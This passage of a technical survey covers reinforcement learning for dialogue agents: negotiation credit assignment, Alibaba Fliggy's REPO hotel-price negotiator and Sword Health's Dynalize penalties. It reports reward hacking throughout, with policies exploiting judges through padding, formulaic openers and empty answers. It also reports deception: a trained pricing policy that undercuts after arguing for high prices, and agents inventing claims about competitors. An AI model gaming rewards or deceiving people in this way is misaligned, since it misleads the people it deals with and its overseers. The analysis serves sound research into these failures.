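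The next table compares two replies that lead to a deal 60% and 50% of the time. It also shows how many simulated messages it takes to score eight candidate replies at each of the buyer's six turns in Liu and colleagues' format, if every simulation runs to the turn limit. The counts exclude the candidate replies.

| Simulations per reply | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Better reply scores higher | Better reply scores lower | Simulated messages |
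|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 30% | 20% | 288 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 48% | 26% | 1,152 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 65% | 23% | 4,608 |
| 64 | 0.063 | 85% | 11% | 18,432 |

In the remaining cases, the replies tie. Playing eight whole negotiations for a terminal reward takes at most 96 messages, so four simulations per reply take 12 times as many messages and sixteen take 48 times as many.

Random errors do limited harm because they partly cancel over many updates. They still waste training because GRPO magnifies chance differences between equally good replies.

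Wu and colleagues reduce the computation needed by stopping each simulation after a fixed number of further turns. They tested limits of one, two and three, and longer simulations generally worked better. Stopping early suits document writing because a judge can score an unfinished draft. In a negotiation, the designer would need another way to estimate the value of an unfinished conversation, because it has no agreed price.

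### One continuation per reply

Conchello Vendrell and colleagues use a single continuation for each reply. In their version of GRPO, they pause a conversation at one of the policy's turns and copy it into parallel branches. The policy writes a new reply in each branch, and every branch continues to the end. The rewards come from the final payoffs, which also depend on later messages, but the update trains only the replies written at the branching point.

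They also adapted two other training methods. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the same branches but compares replies in pairs, making the reply with the higher payoff more likely relative to the other. Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) plays several complete conversations, keeps those with the highest payoffs, and trains the policy to imitate all of its turns in them, including the weak ones.

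The policy and its fixed opponent were both 3-billion-parameter Llama-3 models. They played three games. In the first, they talked and then played rock-paper-scissors. In the second, they repeatedly set prices as two competing firms. In the third, the policy was a buyer and had to agree with the seller on quantity and price. Bargaining power is 0.5 for a balanced deal and 1 if the buyer captures the whole surplus.

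| Training | Rock-paper-scissors wins | Pricing game earnings | Bargaining power | Average payoff in the sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | −0.12 | 0.38 | −334 |
| GRPO | 73% | 0.22 | 0.75 | 176 |
| DPO | 71% | 0.44 | 0.82 | 329 |
| STaR | 51% | −0.05 | 0.34 | −323 |

DPO did best in the two more complex games, and GRPO also turned the buyer's losses into a profit. STaR slightly lowered the buyer's bargaining power, although the paper claims that every method substantially outperformed the untrained model. The researchers think STaR's reliance on successful examples may make it settle too early on the first strategy that works. They don't report how much the results varied between training runs, so the difference between DPO and GRPO is uncertain.

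The rewards also added the bonus for influencing the opponent and the judge's reward for natural dialogue to the payoff. To compute the influence bonus, the researchers got the opponent model's probability of choosing each move, then calculated the best payoff available against those probabilities. This measures a message's effect without playing the game to the end, but it requires access to the opponent.

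In a preliminary version of rock-paper-scissors where the policy could not play paper, the influence bonus raised the policy's win rate from 42% to 56%. A bonus for accurately predicting the opponent's move lowered the win rate to 21%, even though the predictions improved.

Simulation also gives full credit to deception that works. In the pricing game, the DPO policy argued for high prices and then undercut its competitor. This tactic was profitable when the conversation was played to the end, and the payoff included no penalty for it.

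### Learning a reply's value from logged conversations

Jiang and colleagues avoid simulation during the policy update. Their method, Iterative Policy Optimization, learns to predict a reply's final result from conversations that have already taken place. One round has four steps:

1. The current policy negotiates 400 times, and the researchers log the conversations and results.
2. Each of the policy's replies gets the final reward as its label, reduced by a factor of 0.9 for every later turn of the policy.
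3. A network learns to predict the label from the conversation so far and the reply. It consists of a frozen copy of the policy's language model with a small trainable network on top.
4. At points in the logged conversations, the policy writes eight possible replies. The network scores them, and GRPO treats each score as the reward for a single-turn task.

The updated policy then negotiates another 400 times, for four rounds in all. If the lamp buyer writes three messages and earns a final reward of 0.7, the messages are labeled 0.57, 0.63 and 0.70. Unlike the labels in Sotopia-RL, these don't depend on a language model's assessment of which message mattered. Each label is a single noisy sample, but the network can average over similar replies in many conversations.

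The network estimates Q(s, a), the expected final reward if the policy writes reply a at point s and then continues as before. Jiang and colleagues prove that if a new policy's replies have an average Q at least as high as the old policy's at every point, the new policy does at least as well from any starting point. If the new policy writes only the first message and the old policy writes the rest, the expected final reward is no lower, by assumption. The same argument applies when the new policy also writes the second message, then the third, until it writes them all.

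The proof assumes that Q is exact, that the replies are no worse at any point in any conversation, and that the partner keeps responding in the same way. Training meets these conditions only approximately, because the network makes errors and GRPO updates one shared model on a sample of conversations.

A second theorem allows for errors. Let ε be the largest error in the estimated Q, and let δ measure how far the update falls short of the best possible one. The experiments used a discount of 0.9 and no penalty for moving away from the old policy. If δ is the same at every point, the theorem then says

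new value − old value ≥ −10 × (δ + 2ε)

The right-hand side is never positive, so with any error, the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement. It only limits how much worse the policy can get. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0, it allows a loss of 1.0, more than the untrained policy earned in any of the six games, so the case for the method depends on its experimental results.

The table shows average discounted rewards on new scenarios, with Qwen-2.5-7B as both policy and partner. Single-turn GRPO is the same method with the discount set to zero, so only the reply that produces the final reward gets credit. KTO learns from good and bad examples, and labels every reply by whether its conversation ended in agreement.

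| Game | Untrained | Single-turn GRPO | KTO | Iterative Policy Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CraigslistBargain | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Ultimatum Game | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| CaSiNo | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Job interview | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Alliance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Iterative Policy Optimization had the highest average in five of the six games. Its undiscounted rewards also rose in all six, so the policy found better deals as well as faster ones.

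The near tie on CraigslistBargain occurred because the trained seller finished in an average of 1.0 rounds, down from 2.2 before training, which left almost no earlier turns to credit. In CaSiNo, about a quarter of negotiations still failed after the last round of training. That may be why KTO, which rewards agreement regardless of the deal's value, did better there.

Credit for earlier turns seems more useful when the parties can trade. In one Deal or No Deal scenario, the partner wanted the hat most and didn't care about the books, while the policy valued the books and not the hat. Before training, the policy learned the partner's preferences, but its score calculations became confused and it never closed a deal. After training, it asked what the partner wanted and proposed a suitable split in its next message, and each side got 8 of 10 possible points.

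The method needs some successful negotiations to learn from. A smaller Llama model rarely reached agreement in CaSiNo, so nearly all its labels were zero, and its average reward rose only from 0.02 to 0.06. All the comparison methods also trained on logged batches, so the experiments don't show whether learned estimates work better than fresh simulations.

### When the simulated partner differs from the real one

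More simulations reduce random error but can't correct a wrong partner model. In the earlier lamp example, the buyer can accept $44 (a reward of 0.3) or hold out for $36 (0.7). If the simulated seller gives in 70% of the time, more simulations bring the estimated value of holding out closer to 0.49. If real sellers give in only 30% of the time, holding out is actually worth 0.21, and the buyer should accept the $44.

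The simulation also needs the right hidden facts, such as the seller's cost. For a transcript of a real sale, the simulator would have to guess that cost. The guess matters because a seller who paid $37 for the lamp can't profitably accept $36.

One response is to make simulated partners more like people. *TRACER* (2026) describes a simulated user that first learns from real dialogues, then trains by talking with a fixed assistant and is rewarded for staying close to corresponding human conversations. This should reduce the mismatch, but only in situations that the human data cover. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a simulator that learns to play the user and is then frozen while the policy trains against it with GRPO. Freezing the simulator gives the policy a stable partner, but any habit the policy can exploit remains throughout training.

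Making the simulated partner more difficult doesn't necessarily help either. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) kept the task and reward the same but hid parts of the simulated user's replies from the agent. Agents trained with these less informative users, whether throughout, in a mixture or on a gradual schedule, served such users no better than agents trained with fully informative ones.

Jiang and colleagues designed their method for use with logged conversations with real customers, which would remove the need for a simulated partner. In their experiments, however, they generated the logs with a language model, so they haven't yet tested this advantage.

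### When the policy has changed since the estimates

A low opening is worth making only if the buyer can recover from a refusal. If the logs come from an untrained buyer that opened at $25 and then accepted $48 when the seller refused, the estimated value of that opening will stay too low even after the buyer has learned to recover. New logs can correct the estimate only if the buyer sometimes opens low.

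Learned estimates go out of date during each round of training, and Jiang and colleagues warn that repeated updates can push the policy towards replies unlike any in the logs. The network that produces the estimates still scores those replies, but it has no similar results to base the scores on. If no logged buyer ever threatened the seller, for example, a high predicted value for a threat is a guess. Running fresh simulations with the current policy avoids this particular error.

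This may have happened in Alliance, where the average reward on new scenarios fell from 0.65 at the checkpoint with the best training result to 0.51 after the final round. The paper doesn't identify the cause. The researchers chose the earlier checkpoint by its training results, and a firm could likewise keep an earlier policy if a later one did worse.

Jiang and colleagues suggest covering more replies by prompting the policy to vary its tone, message length and other traits while it collects data. But those conversations would reflect how the varied policy performs, so estimating the original policy's values from them would require a statistical correction, which makes the method more complex.

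## Alibaba's hotel price negotiator: three kinds of reward combined

Fliggy, which Hospitality Net describes as the travel division of Alibaba Group, uses a language model to phone hotel managers and persuade them to lower their room prices. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was trained with Reward-Enhanced Policy Optimization (REPO), whose reward combines a reward model, a judge and programmed checks. Unlike the negotiators in the earlier cases, this one has bargained with real hotels in production, but all the researchers work for the company that uses it.

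### What the agent has to do on a call

Each job, or ticket, names a room, a date, a target price and usually a higher acceptable price. Suppose the target is 140 yuan and the acceptable price is 152. The agent states its purpose, explains how a lower price could help the hotel, asks for the manager's lowest price, tries to persuade the manager at most twice, and then ends the call. It stops earlier if it gets a deal. It must never offer or accept more than 152, and if the manager offers less than 140, it must accept immediately.

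One call can cover several rooms, and each room has a selling price that guests see and a take-home price that the hotel receives. Confusing the two is a common error.

The agent's prompt also forbids fabricating information or promising direct gains, and it states that the agent knows only the target price and the current price.

### Three scores for each reply

The reward model learns from 6,632 preference examples, each with a dialogue history, a better reply and a worse one. Language experts labelled about half of them, and Fliggy's negotiators and business experts supplied most of the rest. The model is meant to capture how a good salesperson talks, which is hard to specify in a prompt.

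The judge reads the conversation so far but scores only the newest reply. It starts at 0 and deducts points for faults:

| Fault | Deduction |
|---|---|
| Ignoring an upset manager's feelings, or not pressing a calm one for a lower price | 5 |
| Using internal terms such as "work order", or replying awkwardly | 5 |
| Offering or accepting more than the acceptable price | 20 |
| Offering services outside the job, such as contact over WeChat | 20 |
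| Treating silence as agreement, or bargaining on after the manager has agreed | 30 |

The programmed checks mostly search the reply for text patterns. They detect leaked private reasoning, broken formatting, mixed languages, repeated phrases and internal terms. Zeng and colleagues say that these checks also cover prices, but when they list which score handles which problem, they assign prices to the reward model and the judge. Detecting violations of the 152-yuan limit therefore seems to depend on a language model, although a program could do it exactly.

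The judge's instructions have two other weaknesses. If the judge finds a fault in the agent's earlier turns, it must return 0 for the new reply, regardless of its content. This avoids penalizing a reply for an earlier mistake, but it also means that after one mistake, the agent isn't penalized for any later ones. The instructions also conflict with the procedure, which requires the agent to end the call after two failed attempts to persuade a calm manager, while the judge deducts 5 points for not continuing. Zeng and colleagues removed confidential details from the prompts before publishing them, so the real instructions may differ.

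None of the three scores depends on how the call ends. Zeng and colleagues describe each training example as a query and an output and don't mention a simulated hotel, so the policy appears to write single replies to existing conversations. Unlike surplus formulas, which reward the deal itself, REPO rewards replies that look likely to lead to a deal.

### How the scores combine

REPO adds the judge's score to the programmed checks' score, limits the sum to between −100 and 100, and uses it to scale the reward model's score:

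E = clip(judge + checks, −100, 100)

total = reward model × (1 ± E / 100)

The sign is plus when the reward model's score is positive and minus when it is negative, so a deduction always lowers the total. The earlier preprint, *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), printed only the plus sign. With that formula, a reply with a reward model score of −1 and 25 points of deductions would get −0.75, so breaking the rules would raise a bad reply's total. The corrected formula gives −1.25. The preprint's text already described the corrected behavior, so the mistake may have been only in the printed formula.

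The next example is adapted from one in the preference data. The manager has just rejected 140 yuan and asked how the hotel could operate at such a low price. The judge's deductions follow its instructions, but the reward model's scores and the programmed checks' deduction are invented.

| Agent's reply | Reward model | Judge | Checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathises, says nearby hotels are cutting prices, asks for 152 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
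| Says the same and promises that a colleague will call | 2.0 | −20 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Sympathises and asks for 152, with no claim about other hotels | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Bluntly asks to set the "work-order price" of 152 | −1.0 | −5 | −20 | −1.25 |

The reward model gives a high score to the reply that promises a call from a colleague. The judge deducts 20 points because the promise is outside the agent's job, and the programmed checks find no forbidden text. The reply still scores higher than the honest one, and would score lower only if the deductions exceeded 40 points.

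Deductions also lower the total less when the reward model's score is close to zero. A 20-point deduction lowers the total by 0.4 when that score is 2.0 but by only 0.02 when it is 0.1. If the reward model scores a reply above zero, even 100 points of deductions can't make the total negative. Training can still discourage such a reply, because a second network predicts the expected reward and the update reinforces only replies whose reward exceeds that prediction.

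The reward model's zero point may be arbitrary. Preference training usually uses only the difference between two replies' scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't affect the training. But it does change REPO's totals, and it can reverse their order. Suppose the reply with the promise had 60 points of deductions. It would get 0.8, less than the honest reply's 1.2. If every reward model score were 1.1 lower, the reply with the promise would get 0.36 and the honest reply only 0.1. Zeng and colleagues don't say how they set the zero point.

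### Which score should have priority

Multiplying the scores does protect against one kind of reward hacking. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) shows that when a hard reward and an easy one count equally, a model can abandon the hard one during training. Models rewarded for both correctness and brevity learned to give short, wrong answers. In REPO, a reply can't earn a positive reward just by being well formatted, because the judge and the programmed checks only scale the reward model's score.

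Li and colleagues address this by giving credit for the second reward only when the first is satisfied. With one 4-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of problems solved within four attempts from 22.0% to 58.1%. To choose which reward comes first, they train briefly on each one alone and pick the one that changes the policy least, since an exploitable reward may move the policy far towards a shortcut. Zeng and colleagues gave priority to the reward model without reporting such a test. The test would have been useful because a learned score is an obvious candidate for exploitation.

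A stricter combination would let each of the other scores cancel a reply's reward. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) multiplies a correctness check by a learned score that detects hacked solutions, so either can reduce the reward to zero. In REPO, the reward reaches zero only after 100 points of deductions, and the judge's largest single deduction is 30. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) instead adds a judge's rating and a rule-based check in a ratio of 9 to 1. The check has a small weight there too, but failing it lowers the reward by the same amount whatever the judge's rating is.

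A program can enforce price limits, so the reward doesn't have to. In *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026), a program sets every price and the language model only words the messages. This system reached agreement in 64.4% of negotiations, compared with 69.6% for a language model that set its own prices, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model that set its own prices made 2.64 retractions per negotiation, while the program made none. Fliggy could similarly block any offer above 152 yuan before the manager hears it, but this wouldn't stop the agent from inventing a claim about nearby hotels.

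### What three experts found

Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B-Instruct with REPO and with several standard methods. One was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO simplifies. Like REPO, PPO uses a second network to predict the reward. The GRPO runs used groups of only three replies.

A negotiation specialist, a linguist and a computer scientist then agreed on a rating for each result. They rated 30 production conversations from 1 (unusable) to 5 (excellent) and checked 45 difficult conversations in which Fliggy's previous base model had made mistakes. The preprint reports the same results and is the source of the first two figures for PPO.

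| Training | Average rating | Conversations with an excellent reply | Bad cases fixed | Fixed with no remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3.33 | 3 of 30 | 39 of 45 | 15 of 45 |
| DPO | 3.80 | 10 of 30 | 42 of 45 | 18 of 45 |
| GRPO | 4.30 | 13 of 30 | 32 of 45 | 20 of 45 |
| REPO | 4.63 | 20 of 30 | 42 of 45 | 34 of 45 |

The untrained model averaged 3.43 and gave an excellent reply in 4 of the 30 conversations. REPO, DPO and plain imitation of good replies each fixed 42 bad cases, but REPO's fixes left far fewer problems. REPO's lead over GRPO in clean fixes is unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead in excellent replies, 20 to 13, is less certain, since two equally good methods would show a gap that large by chance about 7% of the time.

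The comparison doesn't show which part of the reward helped, because Zeng and colleagues didn't train versions without the judge, without the programmed checks, or with the scores added instead of multiplied. They credit the reward design because all the reinforcement learning methods had the same training settings and budget. PPO and GRPO presumably used the reward model alone, though the paper doesn't say so. If they did, GRPO's lead of almost a full point over PPO shows that the algorithm matters too.

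They also report the best checkpoint for each method without saying how they chose it. If they chose it using the test conversations, the scores are somewhat inflated.

### How independent the ratings are

The main ratings come from people, so they don't depend on the training judge's model, but they may still depend on its criteria. When Fliggy's team finds a failure in production, it edits the judge's instructions or adds a programmed check, and the 45 bad cases in the test are also production failures. If the team used some failures for both the training rewards and the test, REPO was trained to avoid the kinds of mistakes it was tested on. The paper doesn't say whether the team kept the two sets of failures separate, or whether the experts knew which method had produced each conversation.

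*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows why the criteria matter. Training on a sum of criteria raised a model's coverage score by five points while its appropriateness score, given by the same judge, fell by 28. A judge from the same model family as the one used in training detected the decline but understated it.

Zeng and colleagues also ran a comparison with GPT-5 as the judge, in which REPO led on negotiation effectiveness by 16 percentage points on the bad cases. They don't name the model behind the training judge, so it's unclear whether GPT-5 belongs to the same family. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a higher standard. It uses three judges from different families and gives credit for a criterion only when all three agree that a response meets it.

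### The test on real calls

The ACL paper's most important addition to the preprint is an A/B test on 9,653 real conversations. The test compares REPO with Fliggy's established system, which classifies what the manager wants and responds accordingly.

| Measure | Established system | REPO |
|---|---|---|
| Calls in which the manager answers the agent's first message | 46.72% | 58.86% |
| Tickets that end in agreement | 19.32% | 25.26% |

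Both differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001), and they reflect hotels' behavior rather than a judge's opinion of the replies. Zeng and colleagues say a success rate of about 25% is comparable to human negotiators' rate, but give no data for the comparison.

Most of the extra agreements may come from the first few seconds of the call. If a ticket can succeed only when the manager answers, dividing the success rate by the answer rate estimates how often the system wins agreement once a manager answers. The result is 41.4% for the established system and 42.9% for REPO. Had REPO's ratio stayed at 41.4%, its higher answer rate alone would have raised the success rate to 24.3%, about five of the six percentage points gained. This estimate is rough because answers are counted per call and agreements per ticket. REPO may also have kept less willing managers on the line, which would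 hide an improvement in persuasion.

The A/B test also can't separate the effect of REPO from the effect of switching to a large language model, because Zeng and colleagues didn't test any of their other trained models on real calls. They say none of those models was stable and compliant enough to deploy.

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a field trial designed to isolate the model's effect. The trial randomly assigns website visitors to no sales agent, a specially trained agent, or a general-purpose model with the same interface, tools and prompt. It also tracks complaints and unsupported product claims, which Fliggy's test doesn't report. The design would suit Fliggy, although Tannenbaum works for the trained agent's vendor and the revenue results need caution. Those results are meant to subtract refunds up to the end of October 2026, but the paper appeared early that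 month.

### Whether the reward counts the hotel's interests

The preprint describes the goal as balancing affordable travel with hotel profits. The ACL version drops that wording and mentions only preserving relationships with partners, which is closer to what the reward contains. The judge's instructions define the objective as lowering prices for the platform's users. The hotel's profit doesn't count, but its experience does to some extent, since the judge deducts points for ignoring an upset manager and the annotators had instructions to make the dialogue more pleasant for hotels.

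A hotel can profit from a lower price if it brings in enough extra guests. Suppose a room sells for 170 yuan a night and costs the hotel 60 yuan to provide. Ignoring commission, a cut to 140 yuan reduces the profit per room from 110 to 80 yuan, so the hotel has to sell about 38% more rooms to earn the same total profit. Zeng and colleagues report neither bookings nor hotel revenue after the price cuts, so the A/B test doesn't show whether the hotels gained from agreeing.

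The preference data also seem to reward claims that the agent can't support. In one example, a manager asks whether a price of 83 yuan would leave any profit. The preferred reply is "Of course there would—please don't joke", although the agent has no information about the hotel's costs. In another, the preferred reply says that nearby hotels are lowering prices, while the rejected one only asks for the same price. Fliggy may well know that competitors are cheaper, since it sets acceptable prices to match them, but the prompt doesn't include such facts in its list of what the agent knows.

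The judge's published instructions include no deduction for invented facts, so the main safeguard against them is the policy's own prompt, which may be weak protection. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for simulated customers, and a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The models were deceptive even when explicitly instructed to be truthful.

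A better judge would receive the facts on the ticket and deduct points for any claim that goes beyond them. In the worked example, the deduction for the claim about nearby hotels would have to exceed 40 points for the honest reply to score higher. Correcting the preference data would help more directly, because it would stop the reward model from favouring the claim.

The reward also doesn't cover whether managers know they are talking to software. The policy's prompt gives the agent a name, calls it Fliggy's top sales rep and doesn't tell it to disclose that it is an AI. Zeng and colleagues treat the answer rate as a sign of how human the agent seems. Tannenbaum cites a 2019 field experiment by Luo and colleagues in which disclosing a chatbot at the start cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Disclosure could therefore substantially change Fliggy's results.

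### Were the new negotiating skills measured?

Zhuang and colleagues claim in their abstract that REPO produced emergent abilities, including proactive empathy and calibrated tactics, that surpass the human-written replies. The ACL abstract omits this claim, but the paper still has a section on emergent capabilities.

That section reports scores from DeepSeek-R1, which rated 20 held-out dialogues at intervals during training. The average rose by about 14 points, or 30%, so the model rated the later replies as more persuasive overall. But its instructions give evidence and data a weight of 10 out of 100, and compliance and truthfulness together a weight of 5. It also can't check whether a claim about nearby hotels is true.

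The only evidence for the specific skills is three selected examples. In one, the manager of an e-sports hotel stays silent after a request for a price of 128 yuan. The human-written reply repeats the request. The trained model says that bookings have been poor, that several nearby e-sports hotels have already cut their prices, and that this hotel has almost no exposure on the platform. In another example, the model says that a lower price will bring in more orders, although its prompt forbids promising direct gains. Zeng and colleagues present both replies as better than the human ones, but they don't check the claims or count how often such replies occurred before and after training.

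Calling these skills emergent is also questionable, because the training targets them. The policy's prompt includes instructions to show empathy and tailor arguments to the hotel, the judge deducts points for ignoring an upset manager, and the preference data favour replies that mention competitors.

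## Dynalize: a language model that revises the reward during training

A policy writes thousands of responses during training, so it has many chances to find behavior that a fixed reward scores too highly. Researchers can correct the reward between runs, as Eureka does with its code, but every correction needs a new run. Dynalize, a method from the company Sword Health, changes the reward during training. A language model reads recent responses, looks for habits that the reward seems to score too highly, and writes penalties for them.

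### Replies that a judge prefers and people don't

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. Another copy of the original model compared each generated reply with the person's real reply, and gave up to 1 point for similar meaning and up to 1 point for including the same information. In the table, a log-probability closer to zero means the model assigns a higher probability to people's real replies. The last column shows how often annotators preferred the model's reply to the real one.

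| Training | Judge's score at the end | Log-probability of real replies | Preferred to the real reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score | 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with private reasoning | 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
| Imitation of real replies | n/a | −1.72 | 47.25% |

The policy that the judge scored higher was much worse at predicting people. The trained policies wrote very long replies, reassured the other speaker needlessly, asked unnecessary questions and repeated recent turns word for word. Some replies listed several alternatives in parentheses. Gandhi and colleagues blocked the simpler tricks with filters and added a reward based on length, but the policy learned others.

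Before training, the researchers checked the small judge against a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. They kept only the two criteria on which Opus agreed reasonably well with people and the small judge agreed with Opus. Those correlations were above 0.5, but they were measured on ordinary replies, before any policy had trained against the judge. The tricks worked less well on Opus, which was too expensive to use for training. Larger judges can also be fooled. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a policy's answers shrank to empty openers such as "Solution", and a 72-billion-parameter judge kept rewarding them.

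### Why one correction isn't enough

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) can often predict which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit first. They multiply the number of responses per training step by how often the policy produces a trick and how often the judge accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a trick that appears in 1% of them and is accepted 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times per step. One that appears in 4% and is accepted 40% of the time is rewarded about 4.1 times, so the policy should exploit it first.

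The trick with the highest product came first in all 12 of Lyu and colleagues' main runs in which exploitation occurred. In two further runs, they blocked the trick that had previously come first, but this delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps before a different trick took over. The delays could be quite different in dialogue, because the policy was a small model solving mathematics problems and they had planted the tricks in its earlier training.

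Another response is to vary the reward during training without writing new criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30% to 50% of the judge's criteria at each step, and scores all responses to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria so that they stay comparable. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on science questions, the average score from a stronger judge late in training was as high as 57.4 with this method, compared with 50.4 without it. But that score had peaked at nearly 70 earlier in the run, so random removal slowed the decline but did not stop it.

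### How Dynalize finds and applies penalties

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, start from a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. For counselling, clinical psychologists made the choices. The policy is Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and each step of GRPO covers 32 prompts with 16 responses each. The reward then changes as follows:

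1. Every five steps, a large model called GLM 5.2 receives 32 responses from the previous step, two from each of 16 groups. It also receives their scores, labels showing which ones beat their group's average, and the active penalties.
2. It looks for flaws in the high-scoring responses and describes them in a sentence or two. A flaw must appear in at least two groups.
3. Another pass discards any proposal that overlaps with an active penalty. At most one new penalty takes effect.
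4. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every response against all active penalties.
5. If none of the sampled responses in a step triggers a penalty, the system retires it.

GLM 5.2 works in the background, so training doesn't wait for it. The reward for a response is

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

Suppose the policy writes four replies to the same patient. The scores below are invented. Baldo and colleagues calculate each reply's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, without dividing by the standard deviation.

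| Reply | Reward model's score | Penalties | Reward | Advantage without penalties | Advantage with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with "Okay", restates everything, asks two questions | 2.4 | 3 | 0.9 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Opens with "Okay", asks one question | 1.9 | 1 | 1.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Responds briefly, asks one question | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Ignores what the patient said | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.3 |

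With the penalties, training encourages the brief reply most and discourages the long one. But it now does much less to discourage the reply that ignores the patient, because the long reply scores just as low.

The size of the penalty needs to suit the reward model's scale. Baldo and colleagues use 0.5 in both tasks and report no tests of other values. Late in training, the reward model's average score was about 1 in counselling and about 12 in story writing, so the same deduction may be more severe in counselling.

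### What the penalties changed

In MindEval, the counselling benchmark, a language model plays the patient for ten turns and a judge rates the conversation from 1 to 6. The story benchmark is scored from 0 to 100. "End" is the average over steps 150 to 200.

| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at the end | Reward model's score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
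| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

Training on the reward model alone produced a higher reward but a worse benchmark score than Dynalize in both tasks. In counselling, it finished 0.45 below Dynalize on the benchmark, and two-thirds of that gap came from its decline after its best checkpoint. Stopping at that checkpoint would have reduced the gap to 0.15, but knowing when to stop would have required the benchmark.

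About half of the gap comes from one of MindEval's five ratings, which measures whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated or formulaic wording. That rating was 1.14 points higher with Dynalize, while the other four were 0.19 to 0.35 higher. The penalties mostly target wording, so this rating was the most likely to improve. The smaller gains in clinical competence and ethical conduct are better evidence that the conversations improved in other ways.

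GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patient and judged the benchmark. When two other models rescored the same conversations, Dynalize still led by 0.46 and 0.64 points, so its lead doesn't depend on using GLM 5.2 as the judge. But GLM 5.2 played the patient in all of these conversations, and no people rated them. The models' agreement could therefore reflect a preference they all share, as could the agreement among five judges in Sotopia-RL.

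By the end of training on the reward model alone, without penalties, over 90% of counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 habits that Dynalize had penalized in its own run. Replies averaged more than four of these habits each, compared with fewer than two with Dynalize. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In story writing, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

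These counts show that the penalties worked as intended, but not that the replies got better, because the same judge applied the same criteria during training. The policy lost little reward by avoiding the penalties. Two penalties lowered a reply's reward by a full point, while the reward model's average score in counselling was only 0.08 lower with Dynalize.

### Training on conversations of up to four replies

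In the main experiment, the policy writes one reply to an existing conversation. It never has to continue a conversation in which it has already said "Okay" three times. Baldo and colleagues therefore ran a multi-turn version for counselling, where the reward model could notice the repetition. The policy writes a reply, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash answers as the patient, and this continues for up to four replies from the policy. The reward model scores each one given the conversation so far. The reward for the whole conversation is

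reward = average of the replies' scores − 0.5 × number of different penalties triggered

Every token in all of the policy's replies gets the same advantage.

The curves have the same shape as in single-turn training. With the reward model alone, the MindEval score rises and then falls while the reward model's score keeps rising, so giving the reward model the policy's earlier replies was evidently not enough to prevent reward hacking. The MindEval score stays high with Dynalize. Baldo and colleagues plot these results but give no averages to compare with the single-turn ones.

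The formula subtracts each penalty only once per conversation, however many replies trigger it. Suppose a habit adds 0.6 to the reward model's score for every reply that shows it, and its penalty is 0.5. If the habit appears in one of four replies, it raises the average score by 0.15, for a net loss of 0.35. If it appears in all four, it raises the average by 0.6, for a net gain of 0.1. When a habit adds more to each reply's score than its penalty subtracts, the policy therefore gets the most reward by repeating it in every reply. Penalizing each reply and then averaging would remove the advantage of spreading one penalty over several replies. In a negotiation, the same rule would penalize a buyer who bluffs in every message no more than one who bluffs once.

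The experiment also tests long conversations less than it may seem to, because its reward averages the scores of single replies and doesn't score how the conversation turns out. All 13 penalties from this run describe something visible in one reply, such as praising the patient too much or asking two questions at once. Several had also appeared in single-turn training.

### The retrained reward model had new flaws

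Dynalize produces a list of exploited habits with examples, which could also help repair the reward model. Baldo and colleagues made about 15,000 new pairs of responses. Each pair contained a high-scoring response that triggered no penalty and a response to the same prompt that triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original training examples. The new reward model agreed with people's choices 78.6% of the time on test data, almost the same as the old one's 78.5%.

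A policy trained on the new reward model went through the same rise and decline, but most of the penalties Dynalize found were different. Earlier penalties had targeted long-windedness, while one of the new ones targeted replies of a single word or fragment, such as "Night." Correcting the preference for padding may have created a preference for replies that are too short, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

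### Which parts would carry over to negotiation

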